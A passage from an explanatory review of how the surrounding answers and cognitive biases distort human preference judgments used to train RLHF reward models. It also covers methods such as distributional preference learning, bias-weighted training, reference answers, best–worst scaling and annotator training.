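The team also ran these equations on preferences derived from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of rated answers. Preferences were circular for 118 prompts and had a clear order for 4,924. More reliance on the current chatbot, or a weaker penalty, produced bigger swings in the circular cases and less variety in the others. The calculations used no language model, and the researchers compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, which makes circles more likely. The results are therefore a better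 guide to which settings are risky than to how often real training goes wrong.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A single score also doesn't show how much an answer's appeal varies. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers. The first is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest, the second is worth 3 in 90% and 1 in the rest, and the third is always worth 2. Their average values are 6, 2.8 and 2. The first answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, but a reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would rank the second answer highest, because it beats the third 90% of the time. A model trained by regression on accurate ratings would learn the averages.

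Their proposed method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the model outputs a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right).$$

If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, A wins 64%. Another version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. In both versions, training fits the spreads to the choices.

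To measure how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m) + \mathbb{E}[s^2]},$$

the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. They tested it on the Anthropic dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. The prompts in the two parts were so different that a model could guess which instruction applied. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction.

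| Labels used for training | $r^2$, mean and standard deviation | $r^2$, ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, since $r^2$ was lowest for the combined data. The researchers also tested the new models on the 187 pairs of safe and harmful answers. The ordinary reward model trained on the combined data had preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of these pairs. The new models did worse when they ranked answers by their mean scores (30.5% and 32.1%). When they ranked each answer by the bottom 1% point of its predicted range, which penalizes answers with conflicting labels, the rate fell to 20.3% for the version with a mean and standard deviation and 13.4% for the version with ten scores. The 20.3% result is only nine pairs better than the ordinary model's, so the improvement could be chance.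 Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was about 66%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

The method can't separate comparison-set effects from disagreement between people. Suppose half of the annotators always love an answer and the other half always hate it. The recorded choices and the predicted spread would be the same if everyone loved the answer after reading weak ones and hated it after reading strong ones, as long as the two situations were equally common. The method also can't detect a bias that affects every judgment of an answer equally. If every annotator saw the answer after the same excellent example, their judgments might agree closely and all be too harsh, giving a narrow spread around the wrong score. Telling these cases apart requires repeat judgments by the same people in different sets.

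### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Instead of counting every judgment equally, a developer could give less weight to those that seem biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had an AI judge estimate the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced each choice. They then multiplied the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model by

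$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply the weight falls around it. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a choice with a 20% chance of bias gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the model treats the choice as almost random, and it has little effect on the scores. The judge assesses the chosen answer and not just the question, so a sound answer to a misleading question keeps its weight.

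The test used two sets of questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. Each question had a correct answer and one that matched the bias. The researchers simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train a small language model.

On 2,900 test questions from the larger set, the model trained with adjusted weights chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. Models trained with a fixed or random $\beta$ did so only about 1.7% of the time, as expected when three-quarters of the labels favor the wrong answer. With equal numbers of biased and correct labels, the figures were 82.7% with adjusted weights and 47.9% with a fixed $\beta$. The smaller set had only 21 test questions. On those, the model trained with adjusted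 weights scored 49.2% and the others 9–10%, but the 8.3-point gain from adjusted weights over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

The method depends heavily on the judge. On the larger set, the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy improved by over 80 points relative to training with a fixed $\beta$. The four types where its accuracy was below 55% improved by at most one point. The team also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge's verdicts were systematically backwards, and reversed those verdicts. They also chose $k$ and $\theta$ using questions with known answers. They compared the method only with fixed and random values of $\beta$, so the results don't show whether the simulated human choices added anything to the judge's own opinions.

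Comparison-set effects would be harder for such a judge to detect. A logical fallacy is often visible in the chosen answer, but a good answer that won because it appeared alongside a weak one looks much like one that would have won anyway. The judge in this test received only the prompt, the two answers and the choice, not the earlier items. Even the whole batch would not show what the annotator would have chosen if the comparison set had been different.

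Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting an AI model overrule people's stated preferences, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown people to be less rational. That defense is weaker for most chatbot comparisons, which have no correct answer to check against. If the AI model mistakes an unusual taste for a bias, the reward model will learn less from people with that taste.

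## Can feedback be collected so that the effects are small?

Correction and averaging both start from judgments people have already made. A developer who can still choose the screens, batches and instructions can try to make the comparison set vary less. But any design only replaces an accidental comparison set with a chosen one, which can also cause problems.

### Reference answers in every batch

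If the same few reference answers appear in every batch, the developer can see how far each batch shifted their ratings and adjust the other ratings accordingly. Educational tests use shared questions in the same way. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that common questions or common test-takers can link two versions of a test, and applies the idea to benchmarks for language models.

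Suppose two reference answers average 40 and 70 in a first round of ratings, and 25 and 50 in a later round with better answers. A gap of 25 points in the later round corresponds to 30 in the first, so

$$\text{first} = 40 + 1.2\,(\text{later} - 25).$$

An answer rated 40 in the later round converts to 58, and one rated 70 converts to 94. The second conversion is much less reliable because 70 lies well above both references, while 40 lies between them. If 25 people rate each reference in each round, with individual errors of 10 points, the references add an error of about 2.3 points to the first conversion and 6.2 points to the second.

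New chatbots tend to write better answers than the old references. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes the same problem with test questions, where a fixed set measures a new model poorly once the model's ability falls outside the range the set covers. Its remedy is to generate new questions near the model's limit and place them on the existing scale. For feedback, a developer could add a stronger reference and use it alongside the old ones for at least one round.

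Sharing annotators between batches is a weaker substitute for sharing reference answers. *Dual Optimal* (2026) puts four kinds of score on one scale without a separate linking step, because the same judges and the same answers contribute to all four. But if an annotator gets stricter in a strong batch, the developer would mistake the strictness for a drop in quality. Even reference answers can fail if annotators recognize them and repeat their earlier scores from memory, which hides the change in standards that the references are meant to reveal.

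### Practice items and balanced batches

Practice gives annotators a sense of the range of answers before their scores count. Under Wang and Pananjady's formula for cautious raters, even an excellent first answer scores 1/2, but after ten practice items, an answer better than all of them scores 11/12. If all ten practice answers are poor, however, a mediocre answer also scores 11/12. Practice items therefore need to resemble the answers that follow. Guideline examples can act as anchors for the same reason.

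For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters scored the same ten chatbot responses on 0–3 scales, then discussed every disagreement of two points or more. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), annotators had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already annotated. The team checked the annotators' work after each batch and had other people redo about 360 responses. Lambert describes a typical six-week contract for preference data in which the first weeks serve partly as calibration and developers can expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones.

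None of these sources compares annotators with and without practice, so they provide little evidence of how much practice helps. Training doesn't guarantee agreement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), annotators had a scoring guide, a reference answer worth 5 out of 5 and half an hour of training. Two annotators gave the same score only 52.2% of the time, and differed by more than one point 17.1% of the time.

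Balanced batches all have the same mix of weak, middling and strong answers, so an answer's rating should depend less on which batch it was in. The developer needs a rough estimate of quality beforehand, perhaps from an existing reward model, and errors in that estimate unbalance the batches. As chatbots improve, the developer also has to keep including old, weak answers. If a quarter of each batch comes from a retired chatbot, a quarter of the ratings go to answers included only for comparison. Those weak answers may also make it harder for raters to tell good answers apart, since listeners in the speech experiment distinguished good systems better when the weak ones were absent.

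The order in which annotators see outputs also needs balancing. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) rotated the outputs of three systems among three annotators, so that each system came first, second and third equally often. But a rotation such as ABC, BCA, CAB puts B straight after A twice and never puts A straight after B. Using all six orders, or a separate random order for each annotator, avoids this.

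### Several answers side by side

In magnitude estimation, an older method described in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017), people compare every item with one fixed reference item. If the reference is worth 100, a sentence that seems twice as good gets 200. *RankME* (2018) added a relative ranking of several systems' outputs and tested this on three systems that turned structured data into sentences. Three crowd workers judged each of 100 outputs per system.

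When workers judged each criterion in a separate task, agreement on overall quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.41 with ordinary six-point ratings, 0.60 with magnitude estimation and 0.68 with RankME. Agreement on quality under RankME was only 0.10 when workers judged three criteria together, so separating the criteria made a bigger difference than ranking the outputs together. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes the competition that the three systems came from. It also used RankME to evaluate 21 systems, with five randomly chosen outputs on each screen.

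Translation researchers have since tested side-by-side judgment more thoroughly. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same professional translators mark errors in one translation at a time, mark errors in two at once, and choose the better of two. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, annotators marked it consistently in 27% of cases when they saw the translations separately and 68% when they saw them together. Annotators working on pairs were also more consistent across translations they did not see together, at 47%. Seeing pairs may have clarified their standards, but the team collected the single-translation judgments a year earlier, so extra experience may also have helped.

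The same study includes a small check on the effect of neighbors. GPT-4's German translations appeared beside two different partners and received nearly the same standardized score with each, −0.29 and −0.31.

Zouhar and colleagues found that stronger neighbors lowered a translation's score by half a point, and they recommend showing three translations at once. With three on screen, two annotators' scores differed by 17.0 points on average, compared with 20.0 when translations appeared alone. But annotators didn't become clearly more consistent with themselves. Their scores for duplicated translations differed by 9.7 points with one translation on screen, 14.1 with two, 10.5 with three and 8.4 with four.

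Showing translations together may also make judges miss faults, since the translators marked fewer errors on shared screens. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), three AI judges were better at ranking translations on accuracy and fluency when they saw two at once, but no better at marking errors. Gemini 3 Flash found 32.5% of the errors when it saw two translations, down from 38.9% when it saw one, although a larger share of the errors it marked were real.

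### Choosing the best and the worst

Best–worst scaling shows people a few items, usually four, and asks for the best and the worst. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs. An item's score is then

$$s = \frac{\text{times best} - \text{times worst}}{\text{times shown}}.$$

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowd workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. They split the responses in half and compared the rankings from the two halves. With about 32,000 responses per half, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings on a nine-point scale. Best-worst choices reached 0.95 with 30% as many responses. The advantage was largest for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst choices and 0.17 for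 ratings.

The saving would probably be smaller for chatbot answers. Each best–worst response requires reading four items, so collecting 30% as many responses still means reading 20% more items. The extra reading hardly matters for single words, but reading long answers takes most of an annotator's time.

The scores still depend on which items appear together. An item would look worse if the others in its group were unusually strong. Kiritchenko and Mohammad placed each term in eight random groups of four, which averages over the pool of terms but doesn't remove the pool's influence.

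Asking annotators to pick the worst answer as well as the best can fix one problem with menus of four. In the Oppenheimer example, the short answer came out ahead because three detailed answers split the votes of the 70% of annotators who wanted detail. If each of the 70% also named the short answer as the worst, each would supply three wins for detailed answers over the short one. The other 30% would each supply three wins for the short answer over the detailed ones. The detailed answers would then win at odds of 7 to 3, as they do on two-answer screens.

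### One criterion at a time

An annotator who has just scored an answer highly for accuracy may be generous about its clarity too. *MEQA* (2025), a framework for assessing benchmarks, recommends designing evaluations to limit this kind of anchoring. In the RankME experiment, the correlation between ratings of naturalness and quality fell from 0.54 to −0.01 when workers judged them in separate tasks. Workers judging naturalness separately no longer saw the source data, which may explain part of the drop. Scores for informativeness and quality, which workers always judged with the data in view, remained closely related.

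Scoring a batch of answers on one criterion at a time can strengthen the influence of earlier answers. If an annotator scores the whole batch for clarity and then starts again for accuracy, each clarity score comes straight after another clarity score. In the headline data, the six ratings between one anger score and the next may have prevented this. Scoring criteria separately also requires annotators to read every answer several times.

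Yes-or-no questions leave less room for a shifting scale. Raters can answer "Does the answer mention the main side effect?" without comparing it with another answer, but they can't do that for "Is it thorough?" Someone still has to choose the questions and their weights. Details of the rating form may also matter. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* required raters to justify a score of 0 or 3 but not a 1 or 2, which might lead busy raters to choose the middle scores.

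### Ties, "cannot judge" and repeated items

A tie option keeps a trivial difference from deciding a comparison, but it can also hide a real one. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses human judgments to tell these cases apart. In 91 of 100 pairs with a moderate difference, both annotators preferred the same answer, so an AI judge that called those pairs ties would be missing a difference that people could see.

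Song and colleagues found that 18.6% of Chinese–English pairs tied when annotators chose the better translation, compared with 7.4% when they marked errors in one translation at a time. More ties aren't necessarily worse, since noise in separate error marking can produce false differences between translations. Tie judgments may also depend on the comparison set, because annotators may decide what counts as "about the same" based on the quality gaps in pairs they have recently seen.

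"Cannot judge" should be a separate option from a tie, because an annotator who doesn't understand a tax question has no reason to think the two answers are equal. If the developer discards the comparisons marked this way, the dataset may lose many of its hardest questions.

Repeated items can reveal an effect if the surrounding answers change, though they don't reduce it. Kiritchenko and Mohammad showed workers 180 terms twice, and 37% of the repeat ratings differed, by an average of 1.27 points. Inconsistency grew with the time between ratings. The researchers also used test items with known answers and discarded all responses from workers who got more than 30% of them wrong. This catches careless workers, but it could also remove people who honestly disagree with the researchers.

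### Teaching people the rule that the reward model assumes

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) try to get people to choose in the way the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people's choices.

Their participants judged short paths in a driving game. Reaching the destination added 50 points, and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. Each move subtracted one or two points depending on the road, coins added a point, and roadblocks subtracted one. Participants learned these values before comparing pairs of paths, most of them three moves long.

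Suppose one path picks up a coin but heads away from the destination. It has scored −2 so far and can earn at most 43 more points. The other path skips the coin and has scored −3, but can still earn 47. The first path is ahead on points so far, which the researchers call partial return. The second has the better possible final score, 44 against 41. Another rule, regret, measures how far a path falls short of the best possible play:

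$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big],$$

where $V^*$ is the most a player could still earn from that position. The second path therefore has less regret. Most RLHF methods assume that people choose by partial return.

The researchers tested three ways of steering people towards one rule or the other:

- They displayed each path's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it. This experiment had 124 participants, including a control group that saw no such figures.
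- They taught people to calculate one of the quantities, worked through an example and gave them 18 practice pairs, 12 of them with feedback. There were ten people in each group. The final question also named the quantity, so the result combines the effects of training and wording.
- They changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret). There were nine people in each group.

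The team fitted a reward function to the choices and calculated the best way to play according to it. They then checked how often that play was nearly optimal in the real game, meaning at least 90% of the way from random play to perfect play.

| Change | Target rule | Choices matching the rule, control | With the change | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity displayed | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
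| Quantity displayed | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

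Displaying the quantities worked well, but it is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Training also had a large effect, but it didn't move people towards regret in the new game. The participants trained on regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained on partial return, and the researchers suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a second game tired them out.

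Training people to judge by partial return made their choices fit that rule much better, but the reward learned from those choices got worse. The researchers attribute this to the dataset having few pairs in which one path ends early, which learning from partial return requires. Performance improved when they added 50 such pairs with simulated labels. Getting people to follow the assumed rule is not enough if the pairs lack the information needed to learn the reward.

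Changing the question had a smaller and less predictable effect. In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge a path by its expected outcome, including luck. The question significantly moved choices towards regret instead.

The evidence on individual people is weak. The significance tests treat choices as separate observations, although each person made about 50. The team excluded 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for poor comprehension or attention. The training experiment's exclusions included nine of the 19 people in the partial-return group but only one of the 11 in the regret group, so the people left in each group may have differed in more than their training. The team compared the learned rewards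 by reading graphs, without significance tests.

#### From driving games to written answers

In the game, everyone learns what a coin is worth and the researchers can check the learned reward against the true one, but nobody can look up the true value of clarity in a medical answer. The rules also differ mainly when more happens after the part being judged. In most chatbot comparisons, people judge single, finished answers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between the rules then effectively disappear. They expect their approach to be most useful for language models that carry out longer tasks.

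The experiments also didn't vary the competing paths to test whether training reduced contrast or similarity effects. For chatbot feedback, the most relevant result is that a question's wording can change which option people choose. Asking people "Which answer would help this user more if they saw only that one?" might reduce the influence of the other answer, but this needs testing.

### Whose standard?

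With a fixed reference answer, all annotators use the same comparison set, and their ratings still depend on it. They may then agree more closely because the reference's faults, such as its length or added warnings, affect all their ratings. Training annotators can also increase agreement by replacing their judgment with the designer's.

The driving experiment provides some evidence for this worry, because some people evidently applied a rule they didn't fully accept. People trained on partial return followed the rule in about three-quarters of their choices, but their average agreement with it was only 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average for regret was 6.3.

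Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their values. People care about coins and sheep as before, but they turn those values into choices the algorithm can interpret. The researchers also argue that training did more than teach people the game. If better knowledge of the game explained the results, the same group should have fitted both rules best, but each group fitted its own rule best.

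This reply is convincing for the game, where the researchers supplied the values and could check them afterwards. It is weaker for written answers. Telling annotators to judge each answer as if the user would see nothing else affects how they compare answers, while telling them to prefer short answers affects what they reward. Many real instructions, such as "ignore tone unless it is rude", affect both.

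Giving people no rule for choosing isn't neutral either. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer?" to reduce their own influence, and the resulting choices matched regret about 70% of the time and partial return about 55%. A developer who asks that question and then fits the usual partial-return model still imposes a standard when fitting it. A written rule at least lets other people see the standard and argue with it. The researchers also suggest collecting separate datasets under different rules, since each can capture something the other misses. For example, partial return reflects that winning a lottery is better than losing one, while regret reflects that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

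### What the designs cost

| Design | Compared with | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three translations per screen | One per screen | 54 seconds per passage instead of 78 |
| Detailed score descriptions and a tutorial | Brief descriptions | 167 seconds per passage instead of 151 |
| Choosing the better translation | Marking errors in one at a time | About a third less, by the researchers' estimate |
| Best–worst choices | Ratings | 30% as many responses for equal reliability, but 20% more items to read |
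| Teaching a rule | Changing only the question | About 30 minutes per person instead of 15 |

The times for teaching a rule and changing the question are inferred from the $7.50 and $3.75 that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid each participant, at a target rate of $15 an hour. Neither figure accounts for the people they excluded. In the question experiment, they recruited 60 people to get 27 usable participants, so each usable participant's labels cost more than twice the $3.75 payment.
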